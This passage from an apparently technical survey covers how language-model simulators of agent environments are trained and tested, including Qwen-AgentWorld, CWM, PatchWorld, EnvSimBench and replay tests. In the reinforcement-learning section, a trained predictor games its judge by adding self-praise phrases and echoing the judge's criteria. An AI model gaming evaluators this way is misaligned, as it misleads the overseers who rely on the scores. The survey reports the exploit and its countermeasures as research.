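The first training stage continues the pre-training of an existing language model. Alongside the trajectories, it includes texts on law, medicine, finance, cybersecurity and industrial control, because simulating a hospital's records system takes some medical knowledge. The model learns to predict the recorded observation one token at a time, by minimising

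$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_i m_i \log p_\theta(x_i \mid h_t, a_t, x_{<i})$$

Here $x_i$ is the $i$-th token of the recorded observation and $x_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before it. The mask $m_i$ is 1 if the token counts towards the loss and 0 if it doesn't. With plain next-token training, every $m_i$ is 1.

The Qwen Team found that many observations teach the model little because the tool mostly repeats its input. Deleting those turns would remove context that later turns depend on, so the team keeps them in the history but masks most of their tokens. To find them, it compares the set of words in the action, $A$, with the set of words in the observation, $O$:

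- **Overlap** is the share of the action's words that reappear in the observation, $|A \cap O| / |A|$.
- **Novelty** is the share of the observation's words that are new, $|O \setminus A| / |O|$.
- **Jaccard similarity** is the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words in both, $|A \cap O| / |A \cup O|$.
- **Length ratio** is the observation's length in characters divided by the action's.

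Suppose an agent asks for the weather in Paris with the words {get, weather, city, paris} and receives the observation {city, paris, temp, 18, rain, wind, north, 12}. Two of the four action words reappear in the observation, so overlap is 50%. Six of the eight observation words are new, so novelty is 75%. The two sets share 2 of 10 distinct words, for a Jaccard similarity of 20%. With single spaces between words, the observation has 37 characters and the action 22, a ratio of about 1.7. The table shows how *Qwen-AgentWorld* sorts turns by these numbers. The weather report counts as retrieval, so all its tokens stay in the loss.

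| Category | Test | Typical case | Tokens that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | novelty ≥ 60%, ratio > 1 | reading a file | 100% |
| Expansion | overlap ≥ 50%, novelty ≥ 50%, ratio > 1.5 | fetching a page with its metadata | 100% |
| Action | novelty ≥ 50%, ratio ≤ 1 or a short reply | sending an email returns "sent" | 100% |
| Transform | novelty < 50%, ratio < 1 | long input, one status word back | 50% |
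| Boilerplate | overlap ≥ 50%, novelty < 50% | an API repeats the request | 10% |
| Echo | overlap ≥ 70%, novelty < 30% | a note-taking tool returns the note | 5% |
| Other | anything else | | 100% |

None of these tests uses the Jaccard similarity, although the team computes it.

The method needs no labels and works for any tool, but word counts don't measure which words matter. Suppose an agent sends {book, flight, ha123, economy, paris} and the system returns the same five words plus "failed". Overlap is 100% and novelty is 17% (1/6), so the method treats the turn as an echo and trains on only 5% of its tokens. The agent's next move depends entirely on "failed", which would usually be masked. This is a new form of the objective mismatch that Lambert and colleagues described. The published scores mostly compare the whole pipeline with the original model, so they don't show how much the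 masking helps or hurts.

### Fine-tuning on a model's own reasoning

After pre-training, the model can continue a transcript with a plausible observation, but it doesn't reason first. Fine-tuning teaches it to work out what the action requests, recall the current state and anticipate the format of the reply before writing its prediction.

Records of real environments contain no such reasoning, so the team had a general-purpose model write it. The model made three attempts at each of 10,250 examples, and a separate judge model chose the best. The team dropped any example whose best attempt scored below a threshold, which left 7,094 examples (69%). Terminal examples survived most often (87%) and web browsing examples least often (60%), so the filter removes more of the material that the general-purpose model handles poorly.

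By the team's account, the training target is the whole winning attempt, including both the reasoning and the predicted observation. The team does not say whether the judge compared the attempts with the recorded observation. If it did not, recorded data enters this stage only through the inputs, and the model learns to imitate what another model considers a likely reply.

### A reward from a judge and some rules

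During reinforcement learning, a judge model compares the model's prediction with the recorded observation and scores it from 1 to 5 on format, factual accuracy, consistency with earlier turns, realism and quality, meaning that it includes what matters without padding. The reward is the average score multiplied by 5, so it ranges from 5 to 25, or 0 if the judge fails to return a valid score. Some examples also come with a small program that checks the prediction and returns 25 if it passes and 0 if it fails. The team mixes judge and program rewards in a ratio of 9 to 1.

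Suppose the judge gives a prediction scores of 4, 3, 4, 4 and 3. The average is 3.6, which converts to 18 points. If the ratio works as a weighting within one example, the total is $0.9 \times 18 + 0.1 \times 25 = 18.7$ when the prediction passes the program's check and 16.2 when it fails. Failing the check lowers the total by 2.5 points, about as much as losing three points across the judge's five scores. The program therefore limits how far the judge can mislead the model, but the judge's scores still make up most of the total.

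The judge's instructions treat three kinds of content differently. Text that the session fully determines, such as the contents of a file the agent has just written, must match exactly. Process numbers, timestamps and similar details only need the right format and a reasonable range. Content that existed before the session and hasn't yet appeared, such as an old configuration file, only has to be plausible. This is fair, but it means that a model that invents port 3000 for such a file should not be penalized, even though the real value, 8080, is on record.

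The three stages therefore depend on real observations to different degrees:

| Stage | What the model learns from | Where that comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | recorded observations, plus specialist texts | real environments and existing documents |
| Fine-tuning | reasoning followed by a prediction | a general-purpose model, with another model choosing the best attempt |
| Reinforcement learning | scores for its own predictions | a judge that compares them with recorded observations, plus some programmed checks |

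### What went wrong in reinforcement learning

The team first used every turn of a trajectory as a separate example, and training quickly collapsed. Examples from the same trajectory share most of their text, because the input for turn 10 contains the input for turn 9. The team links the collapse to the "Echo Trap" described in other work on training agents, in which rewards stop varying and the model's behaviour degenerates. When all answers get similar rewards, training has no basis for reinforcing one over another. Using one randomly chosen turn per trajectory solved the problem.

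Two other rewards also worked poorly. In the first, the judge saw the real observation and chose whether the current model's prediction or the original checkpoint's was closer to it. Training was slow because this reward can only be 1 or 0, and the judge's choice was unstable when both predictions were plausible. In the second, the judge decided whether a prediction could have come from a real environment. This barely worked, because the judge has no good basis for telling a prediction from the real text when the two are nearly identical, so the best predictions get close to random rewards.

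The model also learned to raise its scores from the judge by adding phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" to its predictions, or by repeating key terms from the judge's instructions. This is the model exploitation described in the previous section, with the judge now as the flawed model. The team responded with the programmed checks, which praise can't influence, and with the exact-match rule for determined content, under which praise doesn't raise the score. The team also passes only the tagged prediction to the judge, so self-praise in the reasoning has no effect. The model can still put praise in the prediction itself, and this would be hardest to detect in content that only has to be plausible, because the exact-match rule doesn't apply to it.

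Over 440 training steps, the smaller model's format score made 90% of its total gain in the first 90 steps. Consistency with earlier turns rose from 2.81 to 3.10 and took about 250 steps to make 90% of its gain. Factual accuracy rose from 2.03 to 2.26 and remained the lowest of the five scores throughout. Across the whole pipeline, the larger model's average on the team's own benchmark rose from 54.7 to 58.7 out of 100.

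### Rewards that a program can check

A judge model is useful when an observation is long and many replies would be acceptable. In simpler environments, a program can compare the prediction with the record directly. *RLVR-World* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) used rewards from this kind of comparison to train a model of only 1.5 billion parameters.

One argument against plain next-token training is that it optimises a stand-in for what developers want. Evidence for this comes from a video model that predicts what a robot's camera will see. About 20% of the tokens in each frame are the same as in the frame before, and the model learned to exploit this by repeating frames, which it did in 48.6% of its multi-step predictions. The rate fell to 9.9% after a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning with a reward for how closely the predicted frames resembled the real ones.

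One dataset contains 76,369 transitions from 31 text games. Each state is a structured list of objects and their properties, for example that a dish is dirty, and the model predicts which properties change. The prompt also contains the rules of the game, written by experts. This predictor therefore has the full state and the rules, which a predictor with only an agent's history lacks.

Wu and colleagues began with supervised fine-tuning because the base model got almost nothing right. As in the Qwen pipeline, a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, wrote the reasoning. But here they kept only attempts whose final answer matched the recorded state, so the training data combined synthetic reasoning with real outcomes. They collected 4,237 such examples for under $40.

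They then compared two rewards. One pays 1 if everything is right and 0 otherwise. The other also gives partial credit:

$$R = 0.1 \times \text{acc}_{\text{all}} + 1 \times \text{acc}_{\text{changed}} + 0.2 \times \mathbb{1}[\text{all correct}]$$

The first term uses accuracy over all properties, the second uses accuracy over the properties that should have changed, and the last adds a bonus for a perfect answer. Suppose a state has 10 properties and an action changes two of them. A model that copies the old state gets 8 of 10 right but neither of the changes, for a reward of 0.08. A model that gets one change and all eight unchanged properties right receives $0.09 + 0.5 = 0.59$. A perfect answer receives 1.3. The all-or-nothing reward would give the first two answers the same score.

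| Accuracy on test transitions | Nothing changes | Something changes | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 12.0% | 0.1% | 7.1% |
| After fine-tuning | 38.9% | 24.2% | 32.9% |
| Then the all-or-nothing reward | 73.6% | 33.1% | 57.0% |
| Then the partial-credit reward | 83.7% | 33.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-4 | 73.9% | 51.6% | 64.8% |

The small model almost matches GPT-4 overall, but it is far behind on transitions where the state changes. The overall figures imply that about 59% of the test transitions leave the state unchanged. So of the 30 points that the partial-credit reward added to the fine-tuned model's accuracy, about 26 came from correctly predicting no change. The fine-tuning examples had all come from transitions where something changed, so part of this gain makes up for the lack of no-change examples. The two rewards were also used with different mixtures of examples, so the difference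 in results may not be due to the rewards alone.

The mix of changed and unchanged transitions matters because more than 85% of the training transitions leave the state unchanged. Wu and colleagues kept every transition that changed the state and only some of the others. They found that including more unchanged transitions improved accuracy on unchanged cases but lowered it on changed ones. The Qwen Team faced the same trade-off when it dropped unchanged screens.

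Wu and colleagues also trained the model on about 7,000 recorded transitions to predict how web pages change after a click. The reward is the F1 score, which combines the share of predicted changes that occurred with the share of actual changes that the model predicted. Fine-tuning reached an F1 of 49.9%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 65.1%. An agent that used the improved model to compare candidate actions completed 14.3% of its tasks, up from 12.1%.

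Each predicted change has to match the record exactly, including the number the browser assigns to each item on the page. The model may have no way to know some of those numbers, so an otherwise correct prediction can lose credit. The judge in the Qwen pipeline would have accepted any plausible number. Exact matching gives no credit for predictions that merely sound right, but it also penalises harmless differences. The embedding score in *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* falls between these two methods because it tolerates rewording without needing a judge model.

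### Execution traces

All of these methods work with whatever the log contains. For computer programs, a developer can easily produce new records, because running a program shows exactly what it does. Meta's FAIR CodeGen team did this for *CWM* (2025), which introduces Code World Model, an open model with 32 billion parameters.

The training data came from running more than 120 million Python functions and recording the local variables after each line. The executed line is the action, and the new values are the observation. *Debugging code world models* (2026) gives a small example in which a function adds 1 to its input and a program calls it with 3. On entry, the state is x = 3. The next line sets y to 4 and leaves x unchanged. The function returns 4, and the calling program stores it as z. Unchanged values appear as dots, so the model doesn't have to copy them.

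Language models and random generators produced the inputs for these functions, but the Python interpreter produced every observation, so the traces record what the code actually did. They leave out global variables and effects outside the program, such as writing a file. The team also had a language model rewrite 75 million of the traces in plain English, and discarded any rewritten trace whose final output didn't match the real one. This check would miss a wrong intermediate step if the final output was still correct.

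The other main source is 3 million trajectories of AI agents trying to fix software bugs in containers. Some of the bugs are real. The team created the rest by, for example, deleting part of a function or swapping two variables, then checking that the program's tests failed. It kept the failed attempts too, since a wrong fix still shows how the environment responds, but removed trajectories that were too similar to others from the same project. Because observations lack variety, it randomly left half of them out of the loss. This method is cruder than the Qwen Team's word counts, but it isn't systematically biased against short, decisive replies.

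This material made up 30% of a 5-trillion-token training stage, which followed 8 trillion tokens of ordinary pre-training. Another 30% repeated the pre-training data, which the team found essential for keeping the model's general skills. The model then went through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on coding and mathematics.

At its release in September 2025, Code World Model solved 65.8% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, when it could generate several candidate fixes and submit one. It also scored 94.3% on CruxEval Output, a test of predicting what a given function will return, which is closer to what the model learns from the traces. The SWE-bench score is weaker evidence of the traces' effect because the model had also practised fixing software through reinforcement learning, and *CWM* presents its evidence that world modelling helps with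 coding as early results.

### Rules written as code

Code World Model learns to imitate programs, while in *PatchWorld* (Bai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) a language model reads recorded trajectories and writes a program that imitates the environment. Predictions then come from running that program as ordinary Python, without a language model.

The program keeps a belief, its current best account of the hidden state. In ALFWorld, the belief might record which drawers the agent has opened and what they held. For each action, the program updates the belief, writes the observation it expects, and corrects the belief once the real observation arrives.

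Only some transitions fit in a prompt, so the method chooses ones that contrast. It replaces specific names with types, so "take mug 1 from shelf 2" becomes "take OBJ from RECEPTACLE". It then sorts transitions by type of action and by outcome, and takes up to 60 examples spread across the groups. The prompt therefore includes both successful and failed attempts at the same kind of action, and the language model has to write a rule that separates them.

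The method then replays the program on recorded trajectories that the language model did not see. It groups the wrong predictions, ranks them with crashes ahead of wording errors, and sends the worst 16 back to the language model with a diagnosis. In one maze, the program dropped the information about which walls were visible whenever a move was blocked. The language model rewrites the program, and the method accepts the new version only if it does better on the whole validation set. This stops the language model from fixing the 16 examples by breaking other cases. Building a program took 17 to 28 language-model calls per environment, on average. Repair removed 79% of validation errors with the strongest of three language models and 12% with the weakest.

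A rule for "take OBJ from RECEPTACLE" applies to objects that never appeared in the log, so code can extend beyond recorded states, and a developer can read and check it. Its predictions for those states are correct only if the language model produced the right rule. *VisualPatchWorld* (2026) extends the approach to simulated physical systems, where a language model proposes the form of a law of motion and numerical optimisation fits its constants to the recorded data.

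Bai and colleagues tested two versions in seven text environments. One uses only the program. The other adds a lookup table of observations from the training data and returns the stored text when the situation matches a stored one, which happens for about a third of test transitions. They compared both with a 4-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned on the same trajectories using the method from *From Word to World*. To measure the effect on decisions, they had an agent propose several actions, used each predictor to forecast the results, and asked a language model to choose among the actions. The word-overlap score in the table runs from 0 to 1.

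| Predictor | Word overlap with the real observation | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None (agent acts directly) | | 74.4% |
| Prompted 480-billion-parameter model | 0.64 | 75.7% |
| Fine-tuned language model | 0.85 | 63.5% |
| PatchWorld, program only | 0.57 | 76.4% |
| PatchWorld, program and lookup table | 0.69 | 72.9% |

The fine-tuned model predicted observations best, but the agent using it made the worst decisions, worse even than those of an agent with no predictor. The gap was widest in WebShop, where the agent using the model completed 22.6% of tasks and the agent acting directly completed 56.0%. This result fits the objective mismatch described in the previous section, since much of an observation's wording is the same whichever action the agent takes.

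The program's own lead is less secure. It beats the agent acting directly by two points, but that whole lead comes from the maze environment, where the program completed every task and the agent completed 83.3%. Every maze score is a multiple of one sixth, so there may have been as few as six test mazes. Without the maze, the agent acting directly is slightly ahead, at 72.9% to 72.4%. In ALFWorld, every predictor made the agent perform worse, and the program cut the success rate from 17.5% to 6.0%. The maze also accounts for about two thirds of the difference between the two versions of PatchWorld, so the finding that the lookup table improves predictions but harms decisions has little evidence behind it.

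Removing parts of the method had larger effects. Without the contrasting examples, the version with the lookup table completed 60.0% of tasks, down from 72.9%, and its word overlap fell from 0.69 to 0.49. Bai and colleagues attribute these drops to prompts that contained too many successful actions and too few failures for the language model to work out when an action fails.

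## Tests of single predicted steps against recorded outcomes

In the most common test of a world model, a tester cuts a recorded trajectory just after one of the agent's actions and gives the model everything up to the cut. The model predicts the next observation, and the tester compares it with the recorded one. In Bai and colleagues' comparison, the fine-tuned model scored best on word overlap between the two. Nobody has to run the environment again, and a mistake in one prediction can't affect the next because the history always comes from the record. Comparing the texts is difficult because they can differ in many ways that don't matter to an agent as well as in one that does.

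### Ways of scoring a prediction

Suppose an agent in ALFWorld goes to the countertop and the environment returns "On the countertop you see a knife". The prediction "There is a knife on the countertop" is right, but "On the countertop you see a butterknife" is wrong because ALFWorld treats knives and butterknives as different objects.

*Exact match* gives credit only when the predicted text is identical to the recorded outcome. It never credits a wrong prediction, but it can badly understate a model's accuracy, since a correct prediction in different words scores zero. It suits environments where a program fills in fixed templates, because those allow only one correct wording.

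*Word-level F1* combines the share of predicted words that appear in the true text with the share of true words that appear in the prediction. The true observation and the two predictions each have seven words. The correct prediction shares five words with the true observation and scores 71%, while the wrong one shares six and scores 86%.

*Embedding distance* compares vectors that represent the meaning of each text, like the ALFWorld reward described in the first section. This allows for rewording, but a prediction that confuses a knife with a butter knife can also score high because the two are close in meaning. Li and colleagues report one such measure, BERTScore, alongside exact match. When GPT-4o predicted WebShop pages after seeing three examples, its BERTScore was 94%, but only 65% of its predictions were exactly right. On StableToolBench, GPT-4o-mini had a BERTScore of 63%, but none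 of its responses were exactly right. Li and colleagues conclude that similarity alone can't establish that a prediction is correct.

The last option is a *judge* model that grades predictions against the record, like the one used in Qwen-AgentWorld's training. A good judge would accept the reworded sentence and reject the butter knife. But the grades depend on the judge's instructions and on which model is used, and the Qwen Team found that a predictor trained against a judge can learn to get higher grades without predicting more accurately.

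### Five text environments

The clearest evidence that recorded transitions improve one-step predictions comes from Li and colleagues. They had GPT-4o play four text environments for up to 50 turns per episode and kept the failures as well as the successes. For StableToolBench, they used public pairs of API requests and responses. They fine-tuned two small models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on this data and compared them with larger models that were only prompted. A prediction counted as correct only if the text and the success signal both matched the record exactly.

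| Environment | Training samples | Predictor told the hidden state? | Best prompted model, up to 3 examples | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 40,000 | yes | 77.04% | 99.87% |
| ScienceWorld | 40,000 | yes | 73.08% | 98.60% |
| TextWorld (generated text adventures) | 40,000 | no | 49.12% | 70.60% |
| WebShop | 70,000 | no | 66.09% | 79.05% |
| StableToolBench | 160,000 | no | 0.00% | 48.90% |

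The fine-tuned Llama model scored within two points of the Qwen model in every environment. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best prompted model in the first three environments, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was the best in WebShop. The prompted models date from 2024 and 2025.

Adding examples to the prompt did not close the gap with the fine-tuned model. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4o up to 50 examples, but its accuracy stopped improving after 10 to 20. It reached 64% in ALFWorld. In WebShop it peaked at 71% with ten examples, only eight points below the fine-tuned model. General training evidently covers how online shops respond much better than it covers the exact conventions of ALFWorld.

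The fine-tuned models were nearly perfect only in the two environments where the prompt listed the hidden state. TextWorld also follows fixed rules, but its predictor had no such list and was right 71% of the time. Li and colleagues point out that exact match understates the model's accuracy there because TextWorld can describe one state in several ways. The missing list could also explain some of the shortfall. Running ALFWorld without its list would help separate the two explanations and show how much of the 99.87% accuracy there depends on being told what is in the drawers.

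StableToolBench's responses are the least predictable. Word-level F1 on it was 79% after fine-tuning, against 14% for the best prompted model. The paper's text gives the fine-tuned F1 as 49%, but that is the exact-match figure in its table. In one example, a request asked for Japanese banks and their transfer codes, and the real list began with ABN AMRO Clearing Tokyo. The fine-tuned model returned a list in the right format, but its first entry was a "Mukamal Bank" with the code 01234567. The real list can't be worked out from the request, so a model can get it right only if it has already learned those facts.

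### More data and larger models

Li and colleagues repeated the training with 1,000 to 160,000 samples. In the three rule-bound environments, accuracy levelled off at around 20,000 trajectories. In WebShop it kept improving up to about 70,000, all the data they had collected. On StableToolBench it was still rising at 160,000.

The same pattern held for model size. Among Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, the 1.5-billion model captured most of the rule-bound environments, while predictions for WebShop and StableToolBench kept improving with size. A plausible reason is that a few thousand episodes are enough to show every rule of a household game, whereas a shop's catalogue or a bank directory consists of separate facts that the model has to learn one by one.

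The curves measure the benefit of more attempts more than the benefit of more variety, since the 40,000 ALFWorld trajectories come from 2,420 games, or about 17 attempts per game. Collecting the same number of trajectories from more games might have produced a different curve.

One easy way to add variety is to train a single model on several environments. With 1,000 samples from each, joint training improved accuracy over separate training in most environments, especially TextWorld and WebShop, but reduced it in StableToolBench. The joint models saw three to five times as much data in total, so the gains can't be attributed entirely to shared knowledge about how environments work.

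### AgentWorldBench

Exact match would be of little use for a web search or a long terminal session, where no model can reproduce every character. The Qwen Team's AgentWorldBench instead uses a judge to grade 2,170 single-step predictions across seven kinds of environment. The trajectories come from AI agents working on tasks from nine established benchmarks, and the agent in the text environments was mostly Claude Opus 4.6. The team took the first turn of each text trajectory, which has no earlier exchange, the last turn, which has the longest history, and three others at random. It then kept a random half of the selected turns. Inputs average about 12,900 tokens for terminals and 59,300 for tool servers.

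The judge uses the same five criteria as the judge in Qwen-AgentWorld's reinforcement learning. To choose a judge, the team gave three candidates pairs of observations, one real and one predicted, and asked which was real. They chose GPT-5.2, which was right more often than Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. They reasoned that a judge that misses the difference between a real response and a plausible fake can't grade predictions reliably.

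The three candidates gave different absolute scores, with GPT-5.2 the strictest and Gemini 3 Flash the most lenient. They largely agreed on the order of the models, with rank correlations of 0.92 to 0.99, where 1 means an identical order. This agreement is good evidence for broad differences between models but weak evidence for close ones, because swapping first and second place among 16 models lowers a perfect correlation only to 0.997.

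| Model | Average of seven domains | Search | Terminal | Software repositories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-AgentWorld, 397B | 58.71 | 37.82 | 57.73 | 68.49 |
| GPT-5.4 | 58.25 | 37.26 | 53.69 | 66.29 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.80 | 29.30 | 57.51 | 64.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 56.59 | 35.14 | 59.18 | 64.10 |
| Qwen-AgentWorld, 35B | 56.39 | 36.69 | 53.96 | 65.63 |
| Qwen3.5, 397B (before world-model training) | 54.74 | 30.81 | 55.30 | 64.44 |
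| Qwen3.5, 35B (before world-model training) | 47.73 | 25.98 | 46.13 | 47.58 |

The trained 397-billion-parameter model leads GPT-5.4 by 0.46 points, which is too little to settle which one predicts better. Both trained models improved much more over their untrained versions, by 4.0 points for the big model and 8.7 for the small one, but the gains were uneven. The small model gained 18 points on software repositories, while the big one gained nothing on tool servers (68.31 before, 68.24 after).

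These gains may not all be improvements in fidelity. The training judge and the benchmark judge share their criteria, so training rewarded the qualities that the benchmark measures. Some of the gain may come from learning to produce answers that such a judge scores highly, and none of the competing models had that training. The Qwen Team reports that separate checks by program support its main findings, which reduces this concern but does not remove it.

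Of the five criteria, all three judges scored format and consistency highest and factuality lowest. This makes sense because a model can copy the format from earlier turns and check its consistency against them, but it can't work out the contents of an unseen file. Search is the hardest domain, with a best score of 37.82, because its results depend on web pages that aren't in the history.

The table above compares models available in June 2026. In October, *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) ran the benchmark with two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and compared the official single-prompt method with four other ways of building a predictor.

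The Qwen Team also tested whether what a model learns in one environment carries over to others. It took a 35-billion-parameter model with no world-model training and ran reinforcement learning on terminal data alone. After 100 steps the scores had risen in all four text domains:

| Domain | Before | After terminal-only training |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal | 32.8 | 47.0 |
| Software repositories | 52.0 | 63.5 |
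| Search | 20.2 | 32.0 |
| Tool servers | 53.5 | 58.5 |

The team takes this as a sign that the model learned general knowledge about how environments respond to actions. But a model learns very little from terminal sessions about what a search engine will return, and the improvements appeared within the first ten steps. It seems at least as likely that much of the transfer was in how to present a prediction, for example reasoning about the previous state first and leaving out commentary. That would still be useful for a simulator, though it would not add to its knowledge of the environments.

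### EnvSimBench and the state behind the text

A judge that reads only the observation can't tell whether the model correctly predicted the underlying state change. For example, a customer-service tool's reply of "reservation updated" is easy to predict, but the update may involve five fields in a database. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tests predictions of observations and state changes separately.

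They define *environment simulation ability* as how accurately a model predicts both the feedback and the new state that an action produces, given the current state and the code that carries out the action. The prompt contains the entire database, which removes the uncertainty about the hidden state, $p(s \mid h_t)$, from the formula in the first section. It also contains the tool's source code, so the model only has to work out what the code would do.

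The benchmark has 400 such cases from 167 small environments, including a mutual-fund system and a login service, which an automated pipeline wrote as Python programs. Running the program gives the correct answer, so no judge is needed. The model's predicted feedback must exactly match the program's, and so must the state after the model's predicted changes are applied. The table shows how seven large general-purpose models, including GLM-5, did.

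| Fields changed by the action | Correct state, range over seven models | GLM-5: correct feedback | GLM-5: correct state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99–100% | 77% | 100% |
| 1 | 36–72% | 96% | 64% |
| 2 | 8–28% | 92% | 24% |
| 3 | 24–36% | 90% | 28% |
| 4 | 6–30% | 86% | 22% |
| 5 | 0–4% | 90% | 2% |
| 6 | 0–8% | 60% | 4% |
| 7 to 12 | 4–28% | 70% | 28% |

Overall, the models got the state right in 32.5% to 42.3% of cases. Nothing changes in a quarter of the cases, so always predicting "no change" would score 25%. Letting the models reason before answering raised the best overall score only to 43.5%. On a larger set, with 100 cases for each number of changes, accuracy also fell as the number of changes grew, to between 1% and 6% at five changes.

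The decline is uneven because the number of changes only roughly measures difficulty. Blocking ten consecutive dates in a property's calendar changes ten entries, but one rule covers them all, and the models handled that case well. Verifying a one-time password changes only five fields, but each needs its own reasoning, and no model got all five right.

The password example also shows a weakness of exact matching. One of the five fields is the time of the verification, which the program reads from the computer's clock. Qwen3.5-397B identified every field that would change but missed the time by 34 seconds, so its whole answer counted as wrong. AgentWorldBench instructs its judge to accept any reasonable timestamp. Values of this kind occur in about a quarter of the failures on cases with three or more changes, so they account for some of the low scores but not most of them.

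The more worrying failures are those the agent would never notice. On cases with three or more changes, four of the seven models (GLM-5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2) gave exactly correct feedback for between 50% and 64% of the states they got wrong. An agent would read a correct confirmation while the simulated database no longer matched what a real one would contain. Liu and colleagues call this silent corruption, and it would count as a success in a test that scores only the observation.

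Some models also invented rules. In one case, an agent submitted three valid wildlife sightings. DeepSeek-V3.2 rejected them as duplicates made within a minute of each other, although they were more than eleven days apart. Three other models rejected them for invalid latitudes, including 38.75, which is valid. In another case, DeepSeek-V3.2 reported that a task was already complete when the prompt listed it as "in progress". Software often contains checks like these, but this software didn't. The models predicted what such systems usually do, even though the code and data they were given contradicted those predictions.

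Training on recorded transitions helped, but not much. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on 6,230 examples from other environments, and it predicted 45.3% of the states correctly, three points more than the best large model without reasoning. It led by up to ten points on cases with one to four changes, but got only 2% right on cases with five. The ALFWorld result was near-perfect partly because the test games, though new, followed the rules the model had trained on. In EnvSimBench the rules were also new, and the model had to get them from the code. MirrorAPI showed a similar difference between APIs with recorded calls and APIs without any.

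### From one step to a whole task

One-step tests don't measure how errors persist in a simulated rollout, where a database field that the model got wrong at step 3 is still wrong at step 20. If errors were independent, 99.87% one-step accuracy on ALFWorld would leave 96% of 30-step episodes free of errors, while 79% on WebShop would leave only 31% of five-step episodes exactly right. Many of those mismatches would be harmless, so these figures don't predict how often simulated episodes fail. Measuring that requires replays in the real environment, in which Li and colleagues found the ALFWorld simulator far more reliable than the WebShop one.

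The tests also depend on which agent chose the recorded actions. GPT-4o chose them in Li and colleagues' four interactive environments, GPT-4o-mini in EnvSimBench, and mostly Claude Opus 4.6 in the text part of AgentWorldBench. An agent in the middle of reinforcement learning tries commands that none of these models would send, and the scores, like any average over a log, don't cover those commands. AgentWorldBench draws its tasks from sources outside the training data, so it is a fair test of unfamiliar tasks, but a capable agent still chose the actions.

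One-step scores also don't measure whether predictions help an agent choose between actions. An agent that plans has to compare several possible actions from the same point, but the record usually contains the outcome of only the action taken. A model can therefore score well without being able to tell a good click from a bad one. This may partly explain why Bai and colleagues' agent did worse in WebShop with the fine-tuned predictor than with no predictor.

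## Tests of whole simulated episodes and of states missing from the data

In a whole simulated episode, the predictor uses its own earlier outputs as its history. To judge the episode, a tester has to find out whether the real environment would have ended it the same way.

### The replay test

In *From Word to World*, Li and colleagues tested whole simulated episodes by replaying the agent's actions. The agent first attempts a task entirely inside the world model. The testers then discard the simulated observations and run the same actions in the same order in the real environment. If the task succeeds there, the plan the agent formed in the simulator works. For comparison, the agent also attempts the tasks in the real environment in the normal way.

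The consistency ratio is the success rate of replayed actions divided by the success rate of acting directly. If an agent solves 60 of 100 tasks directly, and 54 of its simulated action lists work when replayed, the ratio is 0.9. Li and colleagues ran seven agents, from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in four environments. The table gives averages over the seven agents, mostly for the simulator that Li and colleagues built by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B.

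| Environment | Direct success | Success inside the simulator | Replayed success | Consistency ratio | Ratio with the Llama simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 61.5% | 58.2% | 59.2% | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| ScienceWorld | 45.4% | 42.1% | 41.1% | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| TextWorld | 99.5% | 99.9% | 91.6% | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| WebShop | 30.2% | 21.8% | 20.1% | 0.67 | 0.76 |

The paper's average replayed success rate for the Llama simulator in ScienceWorld, 30.52%, is wrong. The seven agents' rates average 40.54%, and only that figure fits the printed ratio of 0.89. The printed ratios also divide one average by another, so agents that succeed often count for more. Averaging the seven agents' own ratios gives 0.59 for WebShop with the Qwen simulator, compared with the printed 0.67.

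In TextWorld, the predictor matched the recorded text exactly on only 71% of single steps, yet replayed success was 92% of direct success, so most of the mismatches probably didn't matter to the task. The ALFWorld and ScienceWorld ratios, however, come from a simulator that was given the hidden state.

### When the ratio misleads

The ratio carries little information about agents that rarely succeed. GPT-4o-mini solved 7.69% of ALFWorld tasks directly, and its ratio was 1.00 with the Qwen simulator and 1.27 with the Llama one. The 1.27 is consistent with 15 direct successes and 19 replayed ones in 195 games, a difference of only four games. In WebShop, the same agent's ratio with the Qwen simulator was 0.16, based on about one replayed success in a hundred episodes, so a second success would have doubled it.

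A more serious problem than small numbers is that a failed episode looks the same whether the agent would have failed anyway or the simulator caused the failure. GPT-4o-mini fails more than 90% of ALFWorld tasks, and the simulator could have described every one of those failed episodes wrongly without lowering the ratio.

The ratio also leaves out whether the simulator marked the episode a success, which becomes the reward when developers train an agent inside it. In TextWorld, the Qwen simulator marked every GPT-4o-mini game as won, but only 69% of the action lists worked when replayed in the real environment. In ScienceWorld, the simulator marked 46% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's episodes as successes, while 58% of the action lists succeeded in the real environment. It therefore marked at least 12% of episodes as failures even though the actions solved the task.

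The largest gap of this kind comes from a simulator with no training on the environment. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* ran the replay test on a language model that had only a prompt to go on:

| Simulator | Direct success | Success inside the simulator | Replayed success | Consistency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, prompted model | 93% | 97% | 3% | 0.03 |
| ALFWorld, Trace2Env | 93% | 88% | 85% | 0.91 |
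| ScienceWorld, prompted model | 85% | 92.5% | 45% | 0.53 |
| ScienceWorld, Trace2Env | 85% | 87.5% | 60% | 0.71 |

One printed episode shows how this can happen. The agent is holding a tissue box and types a "put" command, which ALFWorld doesn't recognise because its verb is "move". The prompted simulator still reports that the box is now in place. Every later observation is consistent with that report, so the agent completes the task in the simulation and a reader of the transcript would see nothing wrong. On replay in ALFWorld, the box never leaves the agent's hands.

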